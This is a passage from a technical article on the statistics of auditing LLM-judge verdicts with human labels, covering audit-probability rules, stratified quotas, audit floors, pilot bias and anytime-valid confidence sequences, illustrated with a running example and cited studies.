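*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for an estimator that uses the best available prediction of each verdict. In the example, Var(u) is 0.0256, and the optimal rule gives a standard error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.41 for coin-flip audits. A selective rule helps only if the evaluator can tell in advance where errors are likely. If the judge were wrong on 10.4% of transcripts in both groups, u would be the same everywhere and the optimal rule would not lower the standard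 error.

The judge is nine times as likely to be wrong on an unsure transcript as on a confident one, but the evaluator should audit unsure transcripts only three times as often, because the audit rate should scale with the square root of the error rate. Auditing them nine times as often gives the 154/346 split, which is no better than choosing 500 transcripts at random from the whole pool. In general, a coin-flip audit with πᵢ proportional to uᵢ² is no better than a fixed-fraction audit, because every output then has the same value of uᵢ²/πᵢ, and these values add up to exactly the fixed-fraction total.

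The classification rule in Zrnic and Candès omits the square root. For a yes/no outcome, it makes the audit probability proportional to 2 × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the model's probability of a yes. If p is accurate and the prediction is the more likely answer, this expression equals twice the error rate, so in theory the rule is no better than auditing a fixed fraction of outputs. Taking the square root fixes this, as does mixing the rule with a uniform one, discussed below.

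### Dividing audits among strata

With strata, the evaluator chooses a number of audits for each group instead of a probability for each output. Neyman allocation makes the number for stratum h proportional to NₕSₕ, where Nₕ is the size of the stratum and Sₕ is the within-stratum standard deviation of the quantity the evaluator averages. For residuals, Sₕ is 0.198 in the confident group and 0.578 in the unsure group. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 1,582 and 1,157, so 500 audits divide into 289 for the confident group and 211 for the unsure group.

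These standard deviations are slightly smaller than the root mean squared residuals of 0.2 and 0.6 because they exclude each group's average residual, which adds no variance when the number of audits is fixed. Here the difference shifts only three audits between the groups.

The quotas depend on how the evaluator will use the audits. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) show in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* that if the judge's scores F have weight λ, the spread that matters for the quotas is that of Y − λF, where Y is the verified outcome. Full correction sets λ to 1, so the relevant spread is that of the residuals, Y − F. A stratified mean averages only the verified outcomes, which is equivalent to setting λ to 0, so the relevant spread is that of Y.

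The two spreads can lead to quite different quotas. The agent passes 77% of confident transcripts and 44% of unsure ones, so the verdicts have standard deviations of 0.42 and 0.50. Neyman allocation for a stratified mean therefore assigns 386 audits to the confident group and 114 to the unsure group, which is close to proportional and gives a standard error of 1.90 points. The 289/211 split raises the standard error to 2.05 points, worse than auditing 500 transcripts drawn at random from the whole pool. The stratified mean needs many audits in the confident group because it uses only verdicts, while residual correction can also use the judge's labels there.

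The conflict disappears if the evaluator also splits the strata by the judge's label. Every transcript in a stratum then has the same score, so the verdicts and residuals have the same standard deviation within each stratum. For the four strata in the running example, the Neyman quotas are 262 confident passes, 119 unsure passes, 69 unsure fails and 50 confident fails. The standard error is 1.08 points with these quotas, compared with 1.19 with proportional quotas.

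Equal quotas do well in the two-group example only because the smaller group happens to contain most of the judge's errors. With four strata, auditing 125 transcripts from each gives a standard error of 1.31 points, higher than proportional quotas give, because the 6,400 confident passes make up 64% of the pool but get only a quarter of the audits.

Choi and colleagues found a much larger penalty from equal quotas when they audited GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers by confidence group. With 200 labels, equal quotas gave a typical error of 4.56 points over 5,000 draws, compared with 2.46 for proportional quotas and 2.41 for Neyman quotas. Most answers fell into a few confidence groups, so equal quotas used many labels on groups that barely affected the average. Proportional quotas could have matched the precision of equal quotas with about 58 labels.

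The Neyman quotas in that test reduced the error by only 2% compared with proportional quotas, even though they used the true standard deviation in each stratum, which a real evaluator would have to estimate. One reason is that the standard deviation of a pass/fail outcome changes little over a wide range of pass rates, from 0.5 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.4 at 80% and 0.3 at 90%. When an evaluator averages verdicts, Neyman quotas differ much from proportional ones only if some strata have pass rates close to 0% or 100%.

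Choi and colleagues also give a reason to use proportional quotas when the evaluator knows nothing about the spread within each stratum. They use Hoeffding's bound, a worst-case limit on the chance of a large error, which depends on Σₕ Wₕ²/nₕ, where Wₕ is stratum h's share of the pool and nₕ is its number of audits. Proportional quotas minimise this sum. The bound assumes the largest possible spread in every stratum, so it gives no reason to audit one at a higher rate than another.

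### Upper and lower limits on the audit probability

The formula can give probabilities above one, which the evaluator should reduce to one (*clipping*). With 6,000 audits in the running example, the formula gives each unsure transcript a probability of 1.29. The evaluator should then audit all 2,000 unsure transcripts and spread the other 4,000 audits over the confident ones, giving each a probability of 50%.

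The audit floor is the minimum probability of auditing any output. Without it, an output that seems certain to have the right score would get a probability of zero, and the estimate would no longer be unbiased. Gao and colleagues prove that one rule is uniquely optimal given this floor and the upper limit of one. The evaluator divides each output's expected spread by a constant, then raises any result below the floor to the floor and lowers any result above one to one. The evaluator chooses the constant so that the average probability matches the audit budget. If the evaluator already knows the true spreads, no rule that also adapts to past verdicts can improve on this one.

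Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a similar clipped rule for an evaluator who also chooses how many outputs to score. With a $5,000 budget, five-cent judgments and $10 audits, the evaluator in the running example would audit 4.4% of confident transcripts and 13.1% of unsure ones. The standard error would be 1.35 points with 462 audits, compared with 1.54 points with 467 audits for the best fixed fraction.

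A floor on the audit rate also keeps a few audits from having too much influence on the estimate. The overconfident rule in the first table audits only 0.6% of the transcripts the judge is confident about, so each audited transcript represents 160, and a single false pass lowers the estimate by 1.6 points. The 50 audits of these transcripts include two judge errors on average, and about 13% of the time they include none. A floor of 2.5%, half the average audit rate, guarantees 200 such audits and reduces the standard error from 2.28 to 1.26 points.

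The floor makes the estimate less precise when the judge's confidence is justified. If the confident labels were never wrong, the evaluator could use all 500 audits on transcripts the judge was unsure about and get a standard error of 0.45 points. The same floor would leave only 300 audits for those transcripts and raise the standard error to 0.62 points. This increase is small compared with the loss of accuracy the floor prevents when the confidence is wrong.

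### Estimating where the errors are

All of these rules require an estimate of the spread before most of the audits are done. The easiest estimate to obtain comes from the judge's confidence. If the judge gives each output an accurate probability g of passing, and the evaluator uses g as the score, the expected squared residual is g(1 − g), so the audit probability should be proportional to √(g(1 − g)). Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate the squared residual this way, after recalibrating g on verified cases.

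Fisch and colleagues estimate the residual spread in each stratum by combining the judge's probabilities for all its outputs. Liu and colleagues, who average the verdicts within bands of similar scores, estimate how much the verdicts in a band vary by adding the average of g(1 − g) to the variance of g across the band. The first term is the uncertainty about each output's verdict, and the second is the variation in expected verdicts between outputs.

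An evaluator who has past verified cases can train a model to predict the size of the judge's errors. Zrnic and Candès fit such a model to the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. They recommend fitting it on cases that weren't used to train the predictor. For a pass/fail judge, the fitted value is an error rate, so the evaluator should again take its square root.

Auditors can estimate the audit rule from related datasets when the current system has no history. Angelopoulos and colleagues, for example, evaluated one pair of chatbots using a rule estimated from comparisons between other chatbots. This assumes that the judge makes errors on similar kinds of outputs in both datasets, and the evaluation is less precise if it doesn't.

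The last option is a pilot, a first round of audits on the current outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues verify all of the first 200 outputs as a pilot. Gao and colleagues audit uniformly until they have at least 30 labels, then update the rule as more verdicts arrive.

These estimates don't need to be very accurate, because the variance changes slowly near the optimum. In the running example, any number of confident audits from about 235 to 340 keeps the variance within about 5% of its minimum. Overestimating or underestimating the ratio between the two spreads by a factor of two raises the variance by about 13%. The overconfident rule does so badly because it audits unsure transcripts 36 times as often as confident ones, when the best ratio is about three. The square-root rule would produce that ratio of 36 if the judge's estimated error rate on confident labels were 0.03% instead of 4%.

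### When the judge's confidence misleads

Overconfidence on this scale occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues used the 19 question-answering systems in their data to test quotas based on the judge's scores, keeping the ten score bands and the stratified mean. With 250 verdicts per system, these quotas gave a lower mean squared error than proportional quotas for 13 systems and a higher one for six, ranging from 49.5% lower to 71.7% higher.

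The system with the largest improvement had five low-scoring bands in which every answer had the same human verdict. One audit in such a band is as informative as 25, so moving audits to other bands lost no information. For the system with the largest increase, people accepted only 77% of the answers in the top band, and their verdicts had a standard deviation of 0.42. The judge's scores for these answers were almost exactly 1, which implied almost no spread, so the rule cut the band's quota from 25 audits to five. This multiplied the band's contribution to the variance by about six.

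Liu and colleagues checked whether overconfidence was responsible by making the judge's probabilities more or less extreme and recalculating the quotas. Their 27 tests covered these 19 systems and eight comparisons based on human preferences. Making the probabilities more extreme raised the error in 26 tests, while moving them closer to even odds lowered it in 20. In one case the error fell even though the judge's average scores had become less accurate. Moving the probabilities closer to even odds appears to help mainly by making the quotas closer to proportional.

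The preference data showed smaller effects in both directions, from 7.1% lower error to 3.9% higher. Where the error fell by 7.1%, quotas calculated from all the human verdicts would have reduced it by 11.1%, so quotas based on the judge's scores achieved about two thirds of the possible reduction. When the budget was 5% of the outputs instead of a quarter, the judge-based quotas reduced the error by only 2.6%.

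Fisch and colleagues reported more favourable results for residual correction with ten score strata. When they estimated the share of spiral galaxies from images, quotas based on the classifier's confidence narrowed the interval by about 10 percentage points more than proportional quotas did. The extra gain was smaller on Seahorse, a collection of multilingual summaries, and on attributed question answering, the task Liu and colleagues used. However, Fisch and colleagues evaluated only one question-answering system, and the results for the 19 systems show how much the outcome can depend on which system an evaluator picks.

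Disagreement between several judges was a poor guide to which outputs to audit in a simulation by Gao and colleagues. They generated 10,000 outputs with scores from three artificial judges and made the human verdict especially unpredictable for 20% of the outputs. They then compared audit rules using the same estimation method. To reach an interval 6 points wide, a rule that estimated the spread from past verdicts needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform auditing, nearly matching a rule that used the true spread. Auditing where the judges were uncertain did about as well as uniform auditing, and auditing where they disagreed did much worse.

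Judges may agree because they share a mistake, or disagree because one of them is erratic on an easy case, so their agreement is a weak indicator of how unpredictable the human verdict is. The comparison is a little unfair to uncertainty-based auditing, though, because Gao and colleagues made the audit probability proportional to g(1 − g), not its square root, where g is the judges' average score. By the argument above, that rule would do no better than uniform auditing even with perfectly calibrated judges, apart from the effect of the limits on the audit probabilities.

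### Mixing with a uniform rule

An evaluator who only partly trusts the judge's confidence can average the selective rule with a uniform one:

π = (1 − ρ) × selective probability + ρ × uniform probability.

Here ρ is a number from 0 to 1, and both rules use the same number of audits. Averaging the overconfident 50/450 split with the proportional 400/100 split gives 225/275 and a standard error of 1.22 points. That error is lower than with either split alone, because the overconfident split puts too many audits in the unsure group and the proportional split puts too few there.

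Mixing also limits the damage from a bad selective rule. When ρ is one half, every output has at least half its uniform audit probability, so its importance weight is at most double the uniform value. The variance is therefore at most roughly double that of uniform auditing, whatever the selective rule.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) also considers a geometric mixture. It multiplies the selective probability raised to the power 1 − ρ by the uniform probability raised to the power ρ, then rescales the result to fit the budget. When ρ is one half, this is the same as taking the square root of the selective probabilities and rescaling. A rule that audits in proportion to the error rate therefore becomes the optimal rule if the error rates are right.

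Li and colleagues choose ρ using an estimate of the judge's squared error on each output. They try a grid of values and pick the one that minimises the sum of estimated squared error divided by audit probability. But if the error estimates come from the same overconfident model, the resulting rule may still be too aggressive. They therefore allow the squared-error estimates to be wrong by a limited total amount, c, and choose the ρ that minimises the sum in the worst case. In effect, this adds a penalty of c × √(Σᵢ 1/πᵢ²), which grows quickly when any audit probability is small. They choose c by cross-validation.

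One test of the method used a Pew Research Center survey to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. The predictive model was deliberately trained on little data, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Averaged over 500 trials, selective sampling based on those estimates was less precise than uniform sampling, and its precision varied much more from trial to trial. The robust mixture was more precise than both.

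Li and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the mixture is never worse than either of its parts, provided the estimate of ρ converges to the best value. For a few hundred audits, the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

### What a pilot adds

Verdicts from a pilot can reveal judge errors that the judge's confidence doesn't indicate, but a small pilot gives noisy estimates. If the evaluator in the running example uses 100 of the 500 audits for a proportional pilot, the 80 audits of confident judgments will reveal about three errors on average. About 4% of the time they will reveal none, making the estimated spread zero for 80% of the pool. The evaluator then needs a floor or a mixture.

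Ameur and colleagues used a simulation to measure how slowly the benefits of a pilot can appear. They estimated the spread from one wave of audits and applied the optimal rule, with a floor, in the next. The table compares the resulting variance with that of the best possible rule, which would require knowing the true spreads.

| Audit rule | Number of episodes | Variance compared with the best rule |
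|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any tested | 7.7% higher |
| Pilot, then optimal rule | 20,000 | 7.6% higher |
| Pilot, then optimal rule | 100,000 | 3.8% higher |
| Pilot, then optimal rule | 500,000 | 1.8% higher |

With 20,000 episodes, the pilot brought almost no benefit. The best rule was only slightly better than uniform auditing in this simulation, so there was little to gain from learning it. A pilot would help more in the running example, where the variance is about a third higher under proportional quotas than under Neyman quotas.

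In a harder test, Liu and colleagues compared the learned quotas with quotas calculated from the judge's scores alone. They used a fifth of the labels for a pilot, set the remaining quotas from its results, and averaged all the labels within each band. The learned quotas gave a higher error than the score-based ones for all 19 question-answering systems. Averaging the two sets of quotas gave a lower error than the score-based quotas for 17 of the systems, with a median reduction in mean squared error of 7.4%, but it helped in only one of the eight preference comparisons. Using pilot verdicts to set later quotas can also bias the average and make ordinary intervals too narrow, so these gains in accuracy don't carry over to the intervals.

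### Individual probabilities or strata

A rule that gives every output its own audit probability can use finer differences in the judge's confidence than a rule that groups outputs into a few strata. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested such a rule on Chatbot Arena, estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in 1,073 comparisons. The judge was Gemma 3 4B, a small model fine-tuned on comparisons between other chatbots. To reach a typical error of 5 points, the selective rule needed about 40% of the budget required without the judge.

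Two details weaken this result. The verified outcome was the majority preference from ten evaluations by another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and human verdicts may be harder to predict. The 40% also includes the gain from using the judge at all. A fixed-fraction audit with the same judge achieved much of the improvement, and the selective rule was only slightly better on the full set of comparisons. Its advantage was clearer when Angelopoulos and colleagues kept only the comparisons in the lowest and highest quarters of estimated uncertainty, which made the cases differ much more in difficulty.

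The results were similar when they estimated the rule from a 200-output pilot. On human-checked question answering, the selective rule again did little better than auditing a fixed fraction. A rule based on the judge's actual error on every output often did far better than both. They take this gap as a reason to improve uncertainty estimates, but evaluators can't know every error before an audit, so the realistic gain is smaller than the comparison suggests.

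In simulations with pass/fail outcomes, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that selective auditing helped most when the judge's error rate varied widely between outputs. The error rate can't vary much if the judge is nearly always right or is equally unreliable on every output, so selective auditing is less useful in those cases.

Simple stratification can work better than choosing individual outputs to audit. Liu and colleagues applied the robust mixture to their 19 question-answering systems, with a budget of about 250 labels. It had a lower error than uniform auditing with the same pilot and estimator for 18 systems, but it beat a stratified mean with ten score bands and proportional quotas for only four. The original method from Zrnic and Candès, with a cap on the number of labels, beat the stratified mean for seven. An evaluator who compared these methods only with uniform auditing would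 miss that dividing the same scores into bands usually worked better.

Giving each output its own selection probability is risky because each probability depends on a single estimate of uncertainty. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model to predict which benchmark questions a larger model would get wrong. The smaller model was sometimes confident on questions where the larger one was not. Those questions had low selection probabilities and therefore large importance weights, which dominated the estimate. Sampling with individual probabilities did not beat uniform sampling on any of the four benchmarks, even with a better measure of uncertainty.

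Their solution was to use the same information to form five strata. The smaller model answers each question ten times. Questions where all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the others are divided into four by how varied the answers are. The evaluator then sets each quota in proportion to

Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75),

where pₕ is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Within each stratum, the evaluator draws questions at random and averages the larger model's verified results.

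The constant of 0.75 limits how much sampling rates can differ between strata. Since the square root can't exceed 0.5, the highest rate is at most 1.67 times the lowest. The evaluator therefore still checks a reasonable number of questions from a stratum even if the smaller model is confidently wrong about all of it.

With 70 labels, this method had up to 28% lower mean squared error than uniform sampling, and on average it needed 22.9% fewer labels for the same precision. These figures include the benefit of stratification, so the unequal quotas account for only part of the gain. The method's precision was close to that of Neyman quotas based on the true spreads, even though its quotas were always nearly proportional.

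## Confidence intervals, pilot audits and repeated looks

The standard errors so far came from the full table of the judge's errors. A real evaluator never sees that table and has to get both the estimate and its uncertainty from the audits. A *95% confidence interval* is a range produced by a procedure that is meant to include the true value in 95% of repeated audit draws. The percentage of draws in which the range actually includes the true value is the procedure's *coverage*.

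### Computing the interval

With a fixed quota in each stratum, the evaluator calculates the variance of the audited residuals there, sₕ², and combines the strata:

variance of θ̂ = Σₕ Wₕ² (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) sₕ²/nₕ.

Wₕ is the stratum's share of the pool, Nₕ is the stratum's size, and nₕ is the number of audits in the stratum. Choi and colleagues give the same formula for averages of verdicts. The interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

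Suppose the evaluator in the running example uses the Neyman quotas and finds these errors:

| | Judge confident | Judge unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 289 | 211 |
| False passes found | 11 | 55 |
| False fails found | 1 | 21 |
| Average residual | −0.035 | −0.161 |
| Variance of the residuals | 0.040 | 0.336 |
| Contribution to the variance of θ̂ (squared points) | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The estimate is 76.0 − 2.8 − 3.2 = 70.0%. Its standard error is √1.43, or 1.20 points, which gives an interval of ±2.35 points, from 67.7% to 72.4%. Other draws would give slightly different widths, typically around ±2.3 points.

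If the evaluator instead flips a separate coin for each output, the variance comes from the weighted terms themselves. For the pool, it is

(1/N²) × the sum over audited outputs of (1 − πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Fᵢ)²/πᵢ².

For the population, the evaluator computes Fᵢ + (Aᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Fᵢ) for all N outputs, takes the ordinary sample variance of these numbers and divides it by N.

The factor 1 − nₕ/Nₕ is the *finite-pool correction*. It belongs in the formula only if the target is the pool average and the evaluator draws without replacement. For the population average, the correct variance is the pool variance plus Var(Y)/N, which gives ±2.5 points in the example. Just dropping the factor would give ±2.4 points, which is slightly too narrow.

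Some evaluations need only a yes or no, such as whether an agent fails less than 35% of the time. The evaluator can check whether the whole confidence interval lies below the limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead tests the raw proportion of transcripts the judge fails. It uses the judge's estimated error rates to calculate what that proportion would be if the true failure rate were exactly at the limit, then lowers the figure to allow for uncertainty in the error rates. With 500 random audits in the running example, a true failure rate of 35% corresponds to a judged rate of 27.8%, and the allowance lowers the cut-off to 25.3%. The judge fails 24.0% of the transcripts, so the agent qualifies. Feng and colleagues accept that prediction-powered tests detect a safe model more often, but prefer their own test because it shows which of the judge's error rates limits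 the result.

### A guarantee for any sample size

The 1.96 assumes that estimates from repeated draws follow a bell curve. Hoeffding's bound, which Choi and colleagues used to justify proportional quotas, avoids that assumption. For a stratified mean of pass/fail verdicts, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most

2 exp(−2ε² / Σₕ Wₕ²/nₕ).

Setting this to 5% gives ε = √(1.84 × Σₕ Wₕ²/nₕ). With 500 audits allocated proportionally, the sum is 1/500 and the interval is ±6.1 points.

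The normal interval for four strata with the same quotas is ±2.3 points. Hoeffding's bound would need about 3,400 audits to be that narrow, because it is based on the largest possible spread. The bound doubles to ±12.1 points when applied to residuals, which can be −1, 0 or 1 instead of 0 or 1, unless the strata separate the judge's passes from its fails.

Hoeffding's bound is loose in the experiment by Choi and colleagues on GPT-5.5's benchmark answers. With 200 labels in proportional quotas, the bound allows an error above 5 points in up to 74% of draws, while the typical error of 2.46 points implies that about 4% of draws have an error that large. The bound therefore suits an evaluator who needs a guarantee more than a narrow interval.

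### Few audits, few errors and large weights

A normal interval fails most often because the variance estimated from the audits is too low. In the table above, 12 errors among the judge's confident labels account for 60% of the estimated variance. An audit that finds 12 such errors gives a tolerable estimate of the variance, but one that finds one or none does not.

Under the overconfident quotas from the previous section, with 50 audits in the confident group and 450 in the unsure group, the confident audits find no errors about 13% of the time. The confident group is 80% of the pool, and in these draws its estimated variance and its correction are both zero. The evaluator then reports about 72.8% ± 0.9, which excludes the true 70.4%. Across all draws, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 83% of the time. The estimate is unbiased and its variance formula is correct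 on average, but the intervals are narrowest in the draws that miss the errors.

Liu and colleagues found this in real data, with quotas fixed in advance from the judge's scores. For the question-answering system whose top-scoring band got too few audits because the judge was overconfident, the 95% interval covered the truth in only 85.5% of draws. The human acceptance rate in that band was 77%, so a handful of audited answers can easily all pass, which makes the band seem to have no variation. Liu and colleagues suggest merging sparsely sampled strata or giving them more audits, then checking coverage again. An audit floor also helps because it makes such sparse sampling less likely.

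The interval formula matters too when the whole sample is small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compares methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items and builds its recommendations into a Python package, evalstats:

| Quantity | Recommended 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One pass rate | Wilson |
| Difference between two pass rates on the same items | Bonett–Price |
| Average of graded scores with fixed limits | t interval on a logit scale |

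The *Wilson interval* contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is calculated from that possible rate rather than from the sample. If 50 audits find no judge errors, the usual formula gives an error rate of 0% ± 0, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

In the simulations, intervals from the *bootstrap*, which many evaluators would use, were too narrow in almost every setting. The bootstrap resamples the observed cases with replacement and uses the spread of the results, so if all 50 observed labels are correct, no resample can contain an error. For differences between pass rates on the same items, no version reached 95% coverage even with 100 items. A test on real data compared pairs of prompts, drawn from eight that sorted customer-support tickets, on random sets of 20 tickets. The simplest bootstrap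 interval covered the true difference 88% of the time, and a more elaborate version covered it 82% of the time.

Evalstats also applies prediction-powered corrections to these intervals. It does not report intervals based on fewer than 15 human labels, and the recommended minimum in the paper's documentation is 30 per model or condition. When the judge agrees with every label in a small set, the correction treats the judge as perfect. The suggested remedy is to add two invented cases to the labelled set and disclose them. In one, the judge's score is too high by the smallest possible amount, and in the other it is too low by the same amount. Adding these cases to the 50 error-free confident audits widens the interval from ±0.9 to ±4.4 points, so that it includes 70.4%.

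A judge's raw scores need the correction even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. In one simulation, a biased pass/fail judge had a kappa of 0.81 with human raters, which researchers often describe as almost perfect agreement. Tests on its raw scores still gave a false positive about 37% of the time when the two conditions were identical. In a synthetic example, the new version was truly 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but a judge that favoured long answers scored it 0.08 points lower than the old one. Correcting the scores with human labels for 15 items in each condition gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

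### Reusing pilot verdicts

A pilot can improve the quotas for later audits, but those quotas then depend on the pilot's verdicts. As a result, a simple average of all the verdicts in a stratum is biased.

Suppose the judge is wrong on 4% of the items in a large stratum, and the evaluator starts with a pilot of 20 audits. If the pilot has no errors, the stratum looks safe and the evaluator audits only 20 more items. If it has any, the evaluator audits 180 more. The pilot has no errors 44% of the time. It then makes up half of the final sample, and the pooled error rate averages 2.0%. When the pilot does have errors, it makes up only a tenth of the final sample, and the pooled rate averages 4.3%. Because error-free pilots get more weight in the final sample, the pooled estimate averages 3.3% overall instead of 4%.

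Weighting each round separately removes the bias. Choi and colleagues count the pilot verdicts as known results for the pilot outputs, and use the second-round average only for the rest of the stratum:

stratum estimate = (pilot total + number of remaining outputs × second-round average) / stratum size.

The second round is a random sample of the outputs left after the pilot, so its average is an unbiased estimate of theirs, whatever the pilot found. But the pilot verdicts count only for the outputs in the pilot. In a large pool they barely affect the overall estimate, and most of the effort spent on them is wasted. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, this raised the mean squared error by about 19%, even when both rounds had proportional quotas.

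Liu and colleagues also tested a compromise that fixes the weight on each round before any verdict arrives. In the small example, giving each round's average half the weight yields 4% on average, because both averages are unbiased and the weights don't depend on the pilot results. The weights in their test reproduce the ordinary average if the second-round quotas turn out proportional.

Neither remedy restored reliable intervals when the quotas came from a small pilot. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the 19 question-answering systems, with 250 verdicts each.

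| Second-round quotas | How the rounds combine | Coverage across systems |
|---|---|---|
| From the judge's scores alone | Pooled | 93.75–95.08% |
| Halfway between pilot-based and proportional | Pooled | 92.17–94.02% |
| Halfway between pilot-based and score-based | Pooled | 88.09–93.54% |
| From the pilot | Pooled | 75.24–91.22% |
| From the pilot | Weights fixed in advance | 84.97–92.99% |

The halfway rule with 88.09–93.54% coverage is the one that gave more accurate estimates than score-based quotas for 17 of the 19 systems.

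In the last row, both the estimate and its estimated variance are unbiased, so bias can't explain the shortfall in coverage. Liu and colleagues traced it to erratic interval widths. The estimated variance was right on average, but its median was only 55–75% of the true value, with occasional large values offsetting many small ones. When they recomputed the intervals with the true variance, coverage rose to 94–95%. The pooled estimates with pilot-based quotas needed both the true variance and a correction for bias to reach that level.

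These unbiased combinations also lost most of the accuracy gained from the pilot. With pilot-based quotas, fixed weights beat a single round of proportional sampling for one of the 19 systems, while pooling did so for 14. An evaluator who needs a trustworthy interval is therefore usually better off setting the quotas before seeing any verdicts.

Prediction models fitted to the audits need a similar separation. Ameur and colleagues assign every output to one of two waves before auditing anything. The second-wave model may use all the pilot verdicts, plus second-wave verdicts from other cross-fitting folds. The pilot model may use only pilot verdicts from other folds. Because the pilot verdicts determine the audit probabilities in the second wave, second-wave data depend on which pilot outputs the evaluator audited and what the experts said about them. If the pilot model used those data, its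 prediction for an output would no longer be independent of that output's own audit, and the residual correction would stop cancelling the prediction's error.

### Checking the results repeatedly

A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when it is computed once, at a planned point. If an evaluator recomputes it after every batch and stops when the result looks decisive, that chance rises above 5%. The same happens when a team stops auditing once one model seems clearly better than another.

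Ameur and colleagues measured how repeated looks affect coverage in 200 simulated streams of up to 3,000 episodes, computing a new interval after every episode. The ordinary intervals contained the true success rate at every look in only 53.5% of the streams. A confidence sequence, which is designed to contain the true rate at all looks simultaneously, did so in 99.5%. Its intervals were wider on average than the ordinary ones at the final look.

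If the evaluator plans only a few looks, using wider intervals is simpler than a confidence sequence and is enough. With five looks at 99% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is at most 5%, and each interval is 31% wider than a 95% interval. Unlike a confidence sequence, this method requires fixing the number of looks beforehand.

### How a betting-style confidence sequence works

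A hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets against θ, a candidate value for the true pass rate. If θ is the true rate, the bets are fair and the gambler is unlikely to get rich, so a large fortune is evidence against θ. The evaluator runs this calculation for every candidate from 0% to 100%.

For each new output, the procedure in Ameur and colleagues works as follows:

1. Before the audit draw, the evaluator sets the output's audit probability π and predicted outcome m. Both may depend on everything learned from earlier outputs.
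2. The evaluator draws the audit and computes W = m − θ + (A/π)(Y − m), where A is 1 for an audited output and 0 otherwise. This is the output's residual-corrected term minus the candidate.
3. The gambler's money grows or shrinks by a factor of 1 + λW, for a bet that the true rate is higher than θ, or 1 − λW, for a bet that it is lower. The number λ sets the size of the bet.
4. The evaluator rejects every candidate against which the gambler has reached $20. The remaining candidates form the current interval.

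At the true rate, W averages zero at every step, even though the audit probability was 4% last week and is 10% today, because dividing by the probability used at that step cancels the chance of being audited. The gambler's expected fortune therefore stays at $1. A fair game that starts at $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a result called *Ville's inequality*. So the evaluator has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting the true rate, no matter when they look or stop.

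The running example shows how evidence builds up. Suppose the transcripts arrive in a steady stream, the audit probabilities are 3.6% and 10.7%, and the judge's label serves as the prediction. The gambler bets that the rate is below 76%, with λ = 0.02:

| Event | Factor |
|---|---|
| Judge passes, no error found | 0.995 |
| Judge fails, no error found | 1.015 |
| Audit finds a confident false pass | 1.55 |
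| Audit finds an unsure false pass | 1.18 |
| Audit finds an unsure false fail | 0.83 |
| Audit finds a confident false fail | 0.46 |

The first two rows nearly cancel because the judge passes 76% of transcripts. False passes outnumber false fails, so the gambler's money grows by about 0.08% per transcript. It typically reaches $20 after about 3,700 transcripts and 180 audits, at which point the evaluator can rule out 76% as the true pass rate.

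A single audited error can move W by as much as one divided by the audit floor, so λ must stay below the floor or one bad result could lose all the gambler's money. A very low floor forces tiny bets, so evidence accumulates more slowly. Nobody knows in advance which direction or size of bet will work, so the evaluator chooses several values of λ in both directions before the first output, splits the $1 among them, and adds up the proceeds.

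The guarantee doesn't rely on a normal approximation and holds for any number of audits, so the method can also replace a normal interval that looks untrustworthy. But it assumes a stable target, which Ameur and colleagues describe as one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. This excludes an agent that receives updates, a mixture of agents, related tasks, and tasks drawn without replacement from a small benchmark.

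### Empirical likelihood

Gao and colleagues combine betting with *empirical likelihood*, a method that reweights observations until known facts about the data hold exactly. Their procedure learns how much to rely on the judges while the audits are under way. For every output and candidate mean μ, it computes three numbers:

- (A/π)(Y − μ), the weighted gap between the verdict and the candidate;
- A/π − 1, which accumulates above zero if the draws produce more audits than expected;
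- (A/π − 1)m, which accumulates above zero if the audits include too many outputs with high predicted verdicts.

The last two average zero in the long run whatever the true mean is, so a nonzero average means the draw was unbalanced. Classical empirical likelihood finds the weights on the observations that make all three averages zero, and rejects μ if those weights have to be very unequal. The weights are calculated from the complete data, so the test isn't valid at every look.

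Gao and colleagues instead combine the three numbers into one score, choosing the coefficients from earlier outputs to make a wrong candidate easier to distinguish from noise. They bet on this score as described above. They prove that learning the coefficients along the way loses no information about the mean, to a first approximation in large samples. The coefficients also rescale the predictions, so judges whose scores are uniformly too high reduce precision only slightly.

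They tested the method on how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, on the political leaning of news articles, and on the share of headlines containing misinformation. In each case, the sequence contained the true value at every look in more than 95% of runs. The table shows the average number of human labels needed for an interval 10 points wide, both for their method and for robust active inference, the best competing method at this width.

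| Data | Empirical likelihood | Robust active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 870 | 1,100 |
| Political leaning | 483 | 566 |
| Misinformation | 616 | 742 |

Part of the saving comes from the audit rule, which learns where human verdicts vary. Gao and colleagues also ran a simulation that gave every method the same random audits. When the predictions were accurate, the learned coefficients did about as well as ordinary bets on residual-corrected terms, though they needed somewhat fewer labels for narrow intervals. Their advantage was clearer when Gao and colleagues deliberately distorted the predictions. All the real-data tests drew items at random with replacement from a fixed collection, so the target was stable, which may not be true of live traffic.

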